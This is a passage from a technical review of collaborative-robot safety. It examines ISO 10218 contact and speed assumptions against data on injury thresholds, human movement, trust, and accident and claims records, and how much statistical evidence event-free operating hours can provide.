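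The researchers' lowest injury threshold was 0.78 joules, for cuts or scrapes from the pointed corner, but the true threshold may be lower. The lightest and slowest impact they tried with that shape, 1.43 kilograms at 1 metre per second, carried about 0.7 joules, so injuries started almost at the bottom of the tested range. The researchers ask for more tests at lower energies.

They also left force out of their results because they found no interpretable pattern in the readings, even when they compared the readings with the injuries. They suspect the contacts were too short. The sensor took 300 readings a second, so a sharp peak could fall between two readings. This is a problem for a standard that expresses its limits as forces, and it's one reason the group prefers limits on energy, which an engineer can calculate from the robot's mass and speed.

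### Checking the criticisms against the 2025 standard

Much of this criticism refers to the 2016 document or to drafts, but most of it still applies to the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2. According to Zanella and colleagues, Annex M of the new edition repeats the 2016 methods for power and force limiting unchanged, so the problems with the robot's mass, the contact formula and trapped body parts remain. The 2026 study by Kirschner and colleagues cites the 2025 edition and notes that its data come from blunt impacts and do not extend to edged or pointed ones.

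The criticism of the reduced-speed mode is less certain, because Thumm and colleagues were criticising the 2024 draft, and Zanella and colleagues' confirmation concerns only the contact limits. The calculation for the clamped chest is the same in any edition, so an integrator with a heavy robot should do it before treating 0.25 metres per second as safe.

### The case for simple limits

Zanella and colleagues criticize many of the standard's details but also give reasons for keeping low, fixed limits based on pain. Most injury data come from cadavers, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which are informative about severe injuries such as skull fractures but not about minor ones such as a bruised hand. Pain thresholds are easier to measure in living people, and they leave a margin before injury.

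A fixed limit also needs no cameras. If a robot can't detect which part of a person is nearby or whether a wall is behind them, its designer can assume the worst case, a trapped face. Small firms often prefer a fixed limit because it is cheap and easy to check. It also avoids some failures, such as those caused by a bench missing from SARA shield's map.

Simple, cautious limits make the robot slower. Zanella and colleagues calculate that a Franka arm could approach a free hand at an average of 2.2 metres per second without exceeding ISO's limits. Assuming a trapped face instead reduces this to 0.10 metres per second. That may well be acceptable for a light, blunt arm with an undemanding task. But simplicity does not justify a limit that isn't cautious, such as one that allows a 100-kilogram arm to move at 0.25 metres per second or a slow arm to hold a blade.

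### Children, frail people and repeated contact

The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, and Han and colleagues tested only healthy men, so their results can't establish what a child or a frail person can tolerate. A child's arm has less mass, so the contact formula predicts a smaller force in free contact, but there is no child-specific limit to compare that force with. The argument that pain comes before injury is also weaker for people with fragile skin, which may tear before they feel pain, and for people with poor sensation, who may not feel the pain at all.

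Pagliarani and colleagues give the extreme example of a robot working near a premature infant's head or airway, where a safety claim would need evidence specific to that patient. They recommend stating the intended users, the task and the kinds of contact covered in every safety claim. A claim based on ISO's limits would then have to be explicitly limited to healthy adults, so a care home could see that it did not cover the residents.

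Tests on dead tissue can't measure pain, and Kirschner and colleagues could not tell whether a dent in a pig's foot would have become a bruise in a living hand. Only tests on living tissue can show whether a bruise would form.

Repeated contact is the least studied of these cases. Zanella and colleagues warn that when a person and a robot carry or assemble something together, sustained or repeated loads could strain joints and muscles, and that existing standards do not address such injuries. The tissue experiments do not address these injuries either. In the drop tests, each pig claw took three impacts in different places, whereas a worker beside a robot could be bumped on the same knuckle several times in a shift.

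## Studies of how people behave around robots

Many safety proofs and distances depend on assumptions about how people walk, reach, flinch and take short cuts. For example, ISO assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and a speed of 2.0 metres per second for a reaching hand. According to Pilz, designers may use the lower speed for hands as well if the resulting distance is at least half a metre. Researchers can check such figures with a stopwatch or a set of cameras.

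### Walking speed

Yang, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Values for Habitual and Fast Gait Speed in Singapore Adults*, timed 379 healthy adults aged 21 to 80 over 4 metres. The median speed was 1.08 metres per second at their usual pace and 1.55 when they were asked to walk as fast as they could without running. At the fast pace, a quarter of them reached about 1.70 or more.

ISO's figure therefore comfortably covers ordinary walking, but more than a quarter of these adults could exceed it by hurrying, without running. Their top speeds may be underestimates, because people tend to walk faster on a longer track. *A Study in Zucker* (2023), an experiment with small service robots, measured a free walking speed of about 1.3 metres per second before the robot trials began, also below ISO's figure.

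### Hand speed

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also uses a hand speed of 1.6 metres per second to calculate how far a metal press's start buttons must be from the point where the press closes. American standards bodies later adopted this speed for robotic systems, as Garnett (2017) notes in *Revisiting the OSHA Hand Speed Constant*.

The figure comes from an experiment that Löbl published in 1935. Five men pushed the levers of a simulated press and then moved a hand to a target plate, 79 times in all. The fastest reached 1.58 metres per second, and Löbl took the rounded figure as the limit of human ability.

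In *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications*, Garnett, Davis and colleagues repeated the test in 2018 with 60 students aged 19 to 30, using motion capture. The students reached for a target from buttons at waist height and at shoulder height. The researchers estimated that 95% of people would stay below 1.51 metres per second from the waist-height buttons and below 2.83 from the shoulder-height buttons. From the shoulder-height buttons, they estimated that fewer than 10% would stay below OSHA's 1.6 metres per second and about two-thirds would exceed ISO's 2.0.

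The height of the buttons probably matters because a hand leaving a low button has to move backwards and turn before it can go forwards. Jensen and Stobbe (2016), in *Safe Distance for Machinery Actuators*, tested nine students and likewise found that hand speed varied with the position of the buttons and the distance to the target, so no single speed can be right for every layout.

Garnett and colleagues removed one man's results from each data set as an outlier before calculating their percentiles. The man they removed from the high-button data had averaged 3.56 metres per second. Researchers often remove outliers when they want to describe typical people, but a safety distance must also protect people who move unusually fast.

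Garnett's dissertation also covered reaches that did not start from a button, which are more like the reaches people make around a robot. Protecting 95% of people aged 20 to 30 would require assuming a hand speed of 3.5 to 3.9 metres per second. If a machine stops 0.3 seconds after a hand crosses a light curtain, the hand travels 0.6 metres at ISO's assumed speed of 2 metres per second, but 1.17 metres at 3.9 metres per second.

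| Movement | People measured | Result | ISO's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual walk | 379 healthy adults | Median 1.08 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
| Fast walk | The same adults | Median 1.55 m/s, top quarter about 1.70 or more | 1.6 m/s |
| Reach from a low button | 60 students | 95% below 1.51 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| Reach from a high button | The same students | 95% below 2.83 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| Reach from any position | People aged 20 to 30 | 95% below 3.5 to 3.9 m/s | 2.0 m/s |

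These results seriously challenge the assumed hand speeds, including the 1.6 metres per second that SARA shield uses for every part of the body. They don't show how often workers reach that fast. The students were trying to move quickly, on a signal, towards a padded wooden target, and Garnett and colleagues point out that people facing a real risk of amputation might move less aggressively. An installation based on ISO's speeds can have a good safety record if fast reaches are rare or if other safeguards prevent them from causing harm.

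### The path of a reaching hand

Some controllers predict where a person's hand will go as well as how fast. A common model assumes that people move their hands as smoothly as possible, which in its basic form produces a straight path. *An Experimental Validation and Comparison of Reaching Motion Models for Unconstrained Handovers* (Chan, Tran and colleagues, 2021) compared this model with 1,195 recorded handovers between people. It fitted best in only one handover, and one of two models with curved paths fitted best in each of the rest.

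The straight path was wrong by an average of 1.4 centimetres, which many robots could tolerate. In the worst handover, the average error was 12 centimetres. The researchers fitted each path after the movement, when they knew where it ended. A robot has to predict the path while the hand is still moving, so its errors would probably be larger. In about a quarter of the handovers, the giver pulled the object towards their own body before offering it, which a robot could mistake for a change of mind.

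### Startle

People can also move without meaning to. Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Expectable Motion Unit*, seated 29 people at a table with a robot arm and gave them a quiz on a tablet. While they worked, the arm approached and stopped between 0 and 25 centimetres from the tablet. It moved at 0.25 metres per second in some approaches and at 0.55 to 1.0 metres per second in others. Two observers then checked videos of the participants for signs of startle or surprise, such as blinking, freezing, jerking the shoulders or leaning away.

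The researchers used the results to write a program that slows the arm as it nears a person, aiming to keep reactions below 15% of approaches. They tested it on 11 more people and reported success at five of the six distances, which matches one observer's count. The other observer saw reactions in 19% of approaches to 5 centimetres, which would reduce the successes to four. At the closest distance the arm moved at only 3 centimetres per second, yet one observer recorded reactions in 25% of approaches and the other in 50%. With about 20 approaches at each distance, a single reaction changes the figure by 5 percentage points.

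Slowing the arm may therefore be less effective than keeping it a little further away. The researchers counted reactions but did not measure how fast anyone moved, so the study doesn't show whether a startled person stays within ISO's speeds. They also warn against applying the results to other robots or tasks. *PRO-MIND* (2024) later compared a new controller with their startle model, which had the same 15% limit, in simulation, so it did not test whether the limit held for other people.

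Kirschner and colleagues left the robot arm's first approach to each person out of their model because it caused significantly more reactions than later approaches. This makes sense for modelling people who know that the arm may approach, but every visitor and new employee will experience a first approach.

### Habituation and over-trust

People get used to robots fairly quickly. Pereira, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, had volunteers work beside a robot arm on three separate days. They compared two controllers. One checks each movement against everywhere the person could reach, and the other stops the robot when somebody enters a fixed zone. The first reduced stoppage time by 36% compared with the second. Volunteers felt safer over time with both controllers, although the controllers' safety had not changed.

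Some differences in how safe people felt appeared only after repeated sessions, so a single-session study may not predict how people will behave around a robot after a month. With experience, they may flinch less, but they may also stand closer and watch the robot less. Unlike Pereira and colleagues' controller, a robot with a fixed zone and a small margin may rely on people being careful.

People can also keep trusting a robot despite clear evidence that it is unreliable. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 volunteers to a meeting room, which it did badly for half of them. The researchers then released artificial smoke and set off an alarm, and the robot pointed towards an exit that the volunteers had not used before. All 26 followed it instead of leaving the way they had come in. In a smaller follow-up, the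 robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not go back to the entrance.

The volunteers may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger. That would weaken the result as evidence about fires, but less so as evidence about workplaces, where employees may similarly assume that their company would not install a dangerous robot. However, the robot was a guide, and following its directions is different from putting a hand near a moving robot arm.

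Other research has found that people do respond to a robot's mistakes. In their 2026 review, Pagliarani and colleagues cite studies in which trust fell when a robot became less reliable, and others in which trust depended on the size and timing of the errors. Designers can't safely assume that people will notice a fault and keep away, or that they will ignore it.

### Bypassing safeguards

Workers sometimes disable protection deliberately. In 2006, HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, published a survey called *Bypassing of Protective Devices on Machinery*. It estimated that workers bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, either permanently or some of the time. The figure came from questionnaires, not inspections, and concerns conventional machines, so it can't be used as a rate for robots that share space with people. Even a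 much lower rate would matter, because a proof that an arm stops when its scanner detects someone no longer applies once the scanner is disconnected.

When workers bypass a safeguard, it is usually to get the job done. Safeguards can make it slower or harder to set up a machine or clear a fault, and a worker may see the benefit of a bypass many times a day without ever seeing an accident. For example, an operator who starts a press with a foot switch works faster than one who has to move both hands to a pair of buttons, but can also press the switch by accident with a hand inside. Garnett and colleagues describe operators who notice a badly placed piece of metal after the press has started and reach in by reflex to fix it.

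Training and discipline may reduce bypassing, but they do not remove the motive for it. A controller that stops the robot less often, like the one Pereira and colleagues tested, gives workers less reason to defeat it. Only observation over months could establish whether they would leave it alone.

### A trial of deliberate contact

Most of these studies try to keep people and robots apart, but some tasks require contact. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to pick up small objects, such as screws, from a person's open palm. The controller learned in simulation, where it lost points for pressing on the hand with more than 50 newtons, the researchers' threshold for discomfort. On the real robot, they added a program that limits the arm's kinetic energy to 0.30 joules.

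Twelve healthy volunteers each took part in 30 handovers, with three attempts for each of five objects in two positions. Of the 360 trials, 95% stayed under 7 newtons and all stayed under 10. The other 5%, about 18 trials, involved slightly firmer contact but still less than a fifth of the limit, so they were not failures and the 95% is not a safety rate.

More importantly, the force did not exceed 50 newtons in any of the 360 trials. If the trials were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 0.8%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a factory with 500 handovers a day would have four contacts above 50 newtons a day. However, the trials were grouped by person, and finding no problem in 12 people is compatible with a problem that affects up to 22% of similar people, for example because of how they hold their hands.

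The volunteers' behaviour limits the claim further. The researchers told them to act cautiously, and some adjusted their hands to help the robot complete the pickup. In a separate test of 30 reaches, the arm finished within a centimetre of its target only half the time, so this help may have mattered. Mulkana and colleagues say that the adjustments did not affect the force measurements. But they also suggest that differences in hand position help explain why some volunteers experienced higher forces than others. A distracted worker who pulls away or pushes upwards might get a different result. (The degrees of freedom in the paper's main statistical test fit eight participants, not twelve, so the test may have left some people out.)

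Mulkana and colleagues also claim that the energy limit guarantees a force below 50 newtons. ISO's contact model doesn't support this. With the stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre used earlier for a hand, an impact of 0.30 joules against a hand that can't move away gives

*F* = √(2 × 75,000 × 0.30) ≈ 212 newtons

The program also calculates energy from a mass of 0.93 kilograms, which seems low for an arm and gripper. If the real effective mass is higher, the arm can carry more energy than the program calculates. The gentle final approach and cooperative volunteers probably did more than the energy limit to keep forces low in the trial.

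The trial is good evidence that this robot can take small objects gently from careful, healthy adults. Claims about other users would need trials with those users, and claims about the energy limit would need tests in which the robot hits an instrument instead of a hand at the full 0.30 joules.

### What researchers can't ask volunteers to do

Ethics committees would not let researchers test whether a robot injures people by having it hit them at full speed. Researchers also can't ask a volunteer to trip into a moving arm or lean under a descending tool. They make the robot safe first and then study how people behave around it. As a result, there are hundreds of trials of gentle handovers but very few of the events that a safety case most needs to cover.

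The problem is greatest for vulnerable people. *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* describes a robot arm prepared to work beside disabled employees. The researchers limited its torque so that it would push with about 31 newtons, less than half the 65 newtons that ISO allows for the face. This was the right decision, but it means the study concerns reactions to an unusually gentle robot. The calculation also covers only a steady push, and the first peak of an impact could be higher.

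The selection of volunteers also limits these studies. People who are frightened of robots are unlikely to sign up, and researchers often recruit students or colleagues, as with the ten volunteers for BERT2. Garnett and colleagues excluded anyone with an injury that would prevent rapid movement. That was sensible in a study of top speed, but many people work with such injuries.

### Virtual reality, dummies and near misses

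In virtual reality, a person can walk into a robot's path without risk. Pereira and colleagues describe a study in which people wore a headset and worked beside a simulated robot. Those who felt safer were more willing to work with it, and a fence between the work areas made people feel safer. These findings are about attitudes, but to predict an injury, an engineer needs to know how quickly people move and whether they get out of the robot's way. People have little reason to move away from a robot that they know can't touch them.

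Robinette's group studied people in both virtual and physical settings. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), people could use a robot guide to find their way through a virtual maze. When the robot performed badly, they trusted it much less, and their trust was closely related to whether they used it again. But in the smoke-filled building, bad performance made no difference. The tasks differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of virtual reality, but a designer who relied on the maze results would have badly underestimated how many people follow a faulty robot in an emergency.

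Physical mock-ups also need checking. In a 1987 study described by Garnett and colleagues, 60 industrial workers used a simulated press with a moving ram and a mechanism that ejected parts to prompt a sudden reach. A later analysis of that data put the 95th percentile of hand speed from the low buttons at 1.88 metres per second. For the students, who reached for a motionless wooden target, it was 1.51, or 1.61 counting only each student's fastest attempt. The groups differed in age and experience, so the reason for the gap is uncertain, but the gap doesn't fit the idea that a harmless mock-up always makes people faster. Neither study compared its results with reaches on a working press.

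Crash-test dummies and force instruments can take impacts that would be too dangerous for volunteers. They represent the body's weight and stiffness but can't flinch, lean or grab, so they can be used to estimate the harm from a given contact but not how often that contact will happen.

Workplace cameras can record near misses in which real employees, under real time pressure, come too close to a moving robot arm, so researchers don't have to stage the danger. But employees may behave differently if they know about the cameras, and near misses predict injuries only if both have the same causes. Harmless brushes against a slow arm, even if frequent, may be of little use for predicting rare falls against a fast one.

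A reasonable way to check any substitute for a real setting is to compare how the same people move in both during a safe task, such as walking past a stationary robot. If their speeds and distances from the robot differ, engineers should not trust the substitute for dangerous tasks. If they match, the substitute is more credible, but engineers are still assuming that the match would hold for dangerous tasks.

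### Robots at home

These gaps matter most in homes, where nobody trains or supervises the users. Pagliarani and colleagues report that more than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have operated in private homes, and that companies including Tesla, Figure and 1X are developing robots for spaces designed around people. If someone misjudges a humanoid robot that lifts and carries things, it can do much more damage than a small vacuum cleaner.

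Older people are unlikely to walk faster than ISO assumes. *Daily-Life Walking Characteristics of Older Adults* (2025) recorded people aged 70 and over in Norway in daily life. Even their fast walking had a median speed of only 1.08 metres per second for women and 1.19 for men. Falls are the greater problem, and ISO's speeds don't cover them. A head or hand that drops freely by half a metre reaches 3.1 metres per second, almost twice the assumed walking speed. A frail person may also be slower to move out of a robot's way.

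Those speeds also don't cover children under 14, who may chase a robot, climb on it or put a finger into a joint out of curiosity. Researchers could safely study some of this behaviour with a robot whose motors are switched off or very weak. This would at least show where children put their hands, but not what they do when the robot moves quickly towards them.

Pagliarani and colleagues recommend repeated studies with the intended users, along with tests that include blocked views, delays and ambiguous situations. They also recommend reporting rare and extreme behaviour as well as averages, because one unexplained lunge may matter more than many normal trials. For a home robot, the intended users include people who never chose to use it, such as a visiting grandchild or a carer on a first shift.

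## Accident reports and operating records

Accident reports cover people whom no researcher would put at risk in an experiment, such as a mechanic under a stalled machine or a child near a robot at a public show. They also concern robots that somebody had already judged safe enough to use, so they can expose an assumption that every earlier check missed.

### Deaths and the work people were doing

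Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted robot-related deaths in the national census of fatal work injuries. The census has no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. This left 41 deaths in 26 years.

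The robot was fixed in place in 34 of the 41 cases. In 32 of the 41, it hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 people (59%) died while the robot was being maintained. The descriptions give the type of maintenance for 17 of these people, 12 of whom were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. OSHA's technical manual reports a similar pattern from studies in Sweden and Japan, which found that many robot accidents happened during programming, repair, testing or set-up.

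Trials such as the BERT2 handovers study people during the robot's normal task. Mechanics work inside the guards, often because the robot has malfunctioned. Most of the deaths in the accident reports happened during this kind of work, which engineers would leave out if they validated a robot only with its operators.

Nobody recorded how long people spent on maintenance, so the 59% can't be converted into a risk per hour. An hour of maintenance was about 27 times as deadly as an hour of other work if maintenance made up 5% of the time people spent within reach of robots, but only 1.4 times as deadly if it made up half.

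Of the accident descriptions from 2005 onwards, 73% mention maintenance, compared with 42% of earlier ones. The census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011, so the increase may come more from fuller descriptions than from a change in the accidents. Layne treats all such percentages as minimums.

### Injuries

Injuries are far more common than deaths. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims in one state. In 85% of them the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than seven days. Contact with an object or equipment caused 58% of the injuries, overexertion 21%, and falls, slips and trips 11%. In at least 19% of the claims the robot had no power, so no controller could have prevented those injuries.

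Suresh and colleagues' figures can't be used to compare shared-workspace robots with fenced ones. Their "collaborative" category, which contains 76% of the claims, covers any application such as assembly, material handling or welding, whether or not the robot was designed to work beside people, and welders made more claims than any other occupation. Only 31% of the claim descriptions show that the robot had no cage, and 55% don't give enough detail to tell.

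More severe injuries appear in reports that US employers send to OSHA. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, analysed 77 accidents from 2015 to 2022, 54 involving stationary robots and 23 involving mobile ones. They call for guards and sensors that can detect individual limbs, and for measures to prevent finger amputations after contact. A scanner that detects legs at shin height would not protect a worker's fingers at a gripper.

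Robot injuries may be becoming rarer. Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards helped. But they couldn't calculate an injury rate because they had no reliable count of employees, and the fall could partly reflect fewer people working near robots. Universal Robots, a manufacturer with an interest in the result, reports that German accidents per robot fell by about 6% to 7% a year. Robots accounted for 169 of the 35,732 notable accidents with stationary machinery in Germany in 2018. Accidents per robot is a better measure than a raw count, but it doesn't account for how much people work near each robot.

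Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 injuries to operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019 and describes the annual number as more than twice that in OECD countries. Korean factories use unusually many robots, so the higher count doesn't show that each robot is more dangerous.

### Four accidents and their causes

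An accident may happen because a safety function failed, because it worked but the requirement did not cover the situation, or because someone used the robot in a way nobody had planned for. These causes can overlap, as in the best documented of the four cases.

In December 2015, a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old worker at a water bottling plant. According to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle*, the forklift stopped whenever its sensors detected an obstacle, and an alarm sounded until a worker removed it. Strips of plastic torn from pallet wrapping often blocked the sensors. The worker went to remove a strip without cutting the power. Claims Journal (2019) reports that once the plastic was cleared, the vehicle restarted and its raised forks came down.

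The sensors stopped the vehicle for an obstacle and let it continue afterwards, as their designers intended. The requirement did not cover a person standing under the forks to remove the obstacle. *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) describes the plastic as a frequent problem, so somebody had to clear it regularly. Anyone who watched the warehouse for a few shifts could have foreseen the danger, although an investigator could also blame the worker for leaving the power on.

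A door interlock may have had a similar gap. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, gives OSHA's summary of a February 2019 accident. An employee troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed the interlocked door, and the robot arm then caused severe internal injuries. If the interlock worked normally, which the summary doesn't confirm, it showed that the door was shut but not that the machine was empty.

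The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a death in March 2018 that most likely belongs in the unplanned use category. A 63-year-old employee adjusted a sensor in a cell with three robots, then asked the operator to restart them to check that the problem was gone. The employee watched two full cycles and stepped into the cell during the third. A robot came down and pushed the employee's head onto a fixture. It is unclear from OSHA's summary whether the cell had a sensor to detect someone entering, so a failed or missing safety function is also possible.

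The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* is the clearest report of a failed safety function. It describes an accident with a driverless vehicle that carried pallets of tile. In 2019, someone had changed the vehicle's software to let it enter an area that it previously could not. An employee was labelling pallets there when the vehicle set down another load and pinned her between two pallets. A colleague tried to use the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but it failed. Repairing the stop might have reduced the injury, but it would not have restored the employee's main protection, which the software change had removed.

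### A humanoid robot at a public show

A video that spread in June 2026 shows a Unitree G1 humanoid robot kicking a child in the stomach at a show in China's Xinjiang region. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that the child fell but was not seriously injured. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) describes the kick as accidental and says it happened during a martial arts display.

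The video is good evidence that the robot kicked the child, but it doesn't show why. The Reddit post that Prada links to says the robot "goes rogue", and Herda (2026), in *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy*, calls the kick an unexpected attack, but both descriptions are interpretations. Prada also writes that, according to engineers, the robot was working "as intended", but names no engineer and cites no investigation.

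If that claim is true, the robot passed verification but failed validation, because it performed the kick correctly with a child within reach of its foot. The remedy would be to keep spectators further away or stop the routine when someone comes close. If the robot instead lost track of its position or chose the wrong movement, engineers would need to find the fault in the machine.

Prada says the robot weighs about 70 pounds (32 kilograms) and has a joint torque of over 100 newton metres. With the foot 0.6 metres from the joint, that torque would produce a steady push of about 170 newtons. The peak force of a kick could be much higher because it also depends on the leg's speed and moving mass. ISO has no limits for children against which to compare that force.

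### How many hours without an accident

Developers sometimes support a safety claim with a record of operation in which nothing went wrong. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of hours. If dangerous events happen at random with a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the probability of none in *n* hours is

*e*^(−*λn*)

When *λ* = 3/*n*, the probability of no events is *e*⁻³, or about 5%. At any higher rate, the probability of at least one event would have been more than 95%, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the rate.

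The safety level for many shared-workspace robots allows up to one dangerous failure per million hours. To show that a robot has fewer dangerous events than that, its developer needs about three million hours without one. That is about 340 years for one robot running continuously. A fleet of 1,000 robots working eight hours every day would take just over a year, or about 17 months with weekends off.

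Even one event raises the requirement considerably:

| Dangerous events seen | 95% upper bound on the rate | Hours needed to show fewer than one per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6.3 million |

Running hours can also be misleading if people are seldom near the robot, because it can only hurt someone who is there. In Thumm and colleagues' simulation of their camera system, the person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour. At that rate, three million running hours would include only 115,000 hours with someone in the path, and the upper bound for those hours is about 26 events per million hours.

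### Updates and new sites

The formula treats every hour as a sample from the same conditions. A software update can change those conditions, so that past hours may no longer predict future ones. Lützow and colleagues similarly found that a design change removed the statistical guarantee from their brake model. The tile vehicle could have run for years without entering the area where the employee worked, and those years would have been no evidence of what it would do there after the change.

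If the fleet of 1,000 robots receives an update every month, each version runs for about 243,000 hours. A month without an event then gives an upper bound of about 12 events per million hours. The developer therefore replaces each version long before its own record can support a claim of one event per million hours.

Discarding all the operating hours recorded before each update would often be too strict. If an update changes only the colour of a status light, most of the record probably still applies, but engineers have to justify this conclusion about the software by showing what the change can affect. Even a small edit can be dangerous, since changing one area on the tile vehicle's map from excluded to free was enough to cause a serious injury.

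Some developers might release an update to a few robots first. Ten robots working eight hours a day for a week accumulate 560 hours, which is enough to rule out dangerous events that happen more often than about once every 187 hours. A limited release like this would catch an obvious mistake but gives almost no evidence about rare dangerous events.

A new site changes the conditions even if the software stays the same. Suppose people were in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour at the old site and are in it for 30 minutes an hour at the new one. If each minute in the path carries the same risk, the upper bound rises from one event per million running hours to 13. The risk per minute may also rise, for instance if the old site was a warehouse with trained staff and the new one is a shop with children.

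### Missing reports and missing hours

An event-free record is weaker evidence of safety when people don't report every dangerous event. If they report only half, the developer needs six million hours without a report to support a claim that would need three million hours with full reporting.

Even deaths are hard to count. NIOSH, the US government's institute for research on workplace safety, announced in 2017 that it had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne, who also worked there, later found only 41 in a period two years longer. The definition of a robot and the choice of search words can evidently change the total by a third. Layne believes that 41 is probably too low, and that searching for "manipulator" might have found more cases.

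A standard code for robots would make the search much easier. Layne reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the census, was considering one. According to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, investigators in Washington State also had to search injury data for keywords, and a standard classification would help them.

The Ohio figures have further gaps. Suresh and colleagues explain that most very large employers insure themselves and so don't appear in the state's data, which probably excludes many factories with many robots. Workers may also decide not to file a claim because they fear retaliation or don't understand the system. All these US records cover only people at work, so they would not include a spectator kicked by a robot at a show or a resident hurt by one at home.

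Rules for driverless cars can produce fuller reports. In July 2026 a car in Miami Beach hit a cyclist during a U-turn, and the bicycle slid into a Waymo. Although the Waymo was stationary, the company reported the crash under a federal order because the cyclist went to hospital, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The report also states that the automated driving system was engaged. By comparison, a third of the Ohio claims leave out whether the robot had power.

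Better accident reports would still not measure exposure to robots. US deaths in Layne's study rose from 19 in the first half of the period to 22 in the second, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, so the risk per robot may well have fallen. To calculate the risk to a person, researchers would need to know how many hours people spent within reach of the robots, which the census doesn't record.

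### Checking a proof's assumptions in service

A robot's own software can collect some of the missing information and check, while the robot works, whether the assumptions behind a safety proof still hold. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of engineers recommended such monitoring, together with fallback strategies and defined operating limits. The panel gave general advice and did not measure how well monitoring works.

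The earlier example of speed and separation monitoring shows what the software could check. Its proof required a separation of 1.2 metres and depended on four main assumptions:

| Assumption | What the software can measure | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | How far a person moves between readings | Increase the required separation, or stop |
| The system reacts within 0.1 s | Time between a sensor reading and the motor's response | Slow the arm |
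| The sensor locates people to within the margin | Light level, or the measured position of a fixed marker | Slow or stop until conditions improve |
| The arm brakes to a stop within 0.4 s | Duration of each stop | Lower the speed limit and request maintenance |

If the software finds that the reaction time has doubled to 0.2 seconds, the required separation at the original speed of 1 metre per second rises to 1.46 metres. If the controller has to keep the 1.2-metre limit, perhaps because of the sensor's range, it can instead slow the arm to about 0.78 metres per second. The shorter braking distance makes up for the longer reaction time.

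A change in human speed is harder to handle because the software needs time to measure it. In the earlier example of a person running at 2.5 metres per second, the person and the arm get another 0.7 metres closer during a 0.2-second measurement, so the sensor must detect the runner at least 2.35 metres away instead of 1.65. Someone who stands 1.3 metres from the arm and suddenly lunges at that speed will be too close before the software can respond. The designer has to allow for such a movement in advance, by assuming a higher speed or by making the arm slow enough for contact to be harmless.

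Monitoring also fails if it relies on the sensor whose accuracy is in doubt. Software that checked only the readings of the factory's scanner would not have detected the worker behind the bench, but a camera above the bench could have. Checking that a camera can still see a fixed marker would not confirm that it can recognise a person.

Stopping is not always safe, since a stopped arm can keep a hand trapped and a humanoid that cuts power to its legs may fall on someone. Designers therefore have to validate the fallback as well as the normal behaviour. They also need to limit false alarms, which could lead workers to bypass the monitor.

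When the software records each time an assumption fails, engineers can learn from events that hurt nobody. If people approached the robot faster than the assumed 1.6 metres per second ten times in the first 1,000 hours, that would show the assumption is wrong for that site. Accident records would take millions more hours to support a claim about rare events. The log can also record how long people spend within the robot's reach, which provides the exposure hours missing from accident statistics.

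The driverless forklift already stopped and sounded an alarm when plastic blocked its sensors. The company could have used a log of those stops to see how often workers had to approach the vehicle to remove the plastic. Someone would still have had to read the log, watch the workers remove the plastic and notice that they were standing under the forks.

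## What certification requires and who must validate what

The forklift's maker, the firm that installed it and the bottling company could each have left the plastic strips for another to deal with. Safety standards and laws try to prevent this by assigning each party its own checks. For most industrial robots in Europe, the firm that completes the installation, rather than an outside inspector, assesses it and signs a declaration that it meets the law, so safety depends heavily on whether that firm tests the right things.

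The standards are voluntary, as the testing company Intertek (2026) points out. Firms follow them mainly for a legal benefit called presumption of conformity. If the European Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, engineers call it "harmonised", and authorities assume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

Three ISO standards matter most for a workcell like the factory's. ISO 12100 covers risk assessment for all machines, and ISO 13849 covers the reliability of their safety functions. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, with one part for the robot and another for its application. ISO 10218 takes precedence over the two general standards where they differ.

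### Starting with a risk assessment

Suppose the factory hires an integrator to rebuild the castings workcell after the accident at the bench. Under ISO 12100, the integrator works through four steps:

1. Define the limits of the machine, including its intended use, foreseeable misuse, the space it needs and the people who will be near it.
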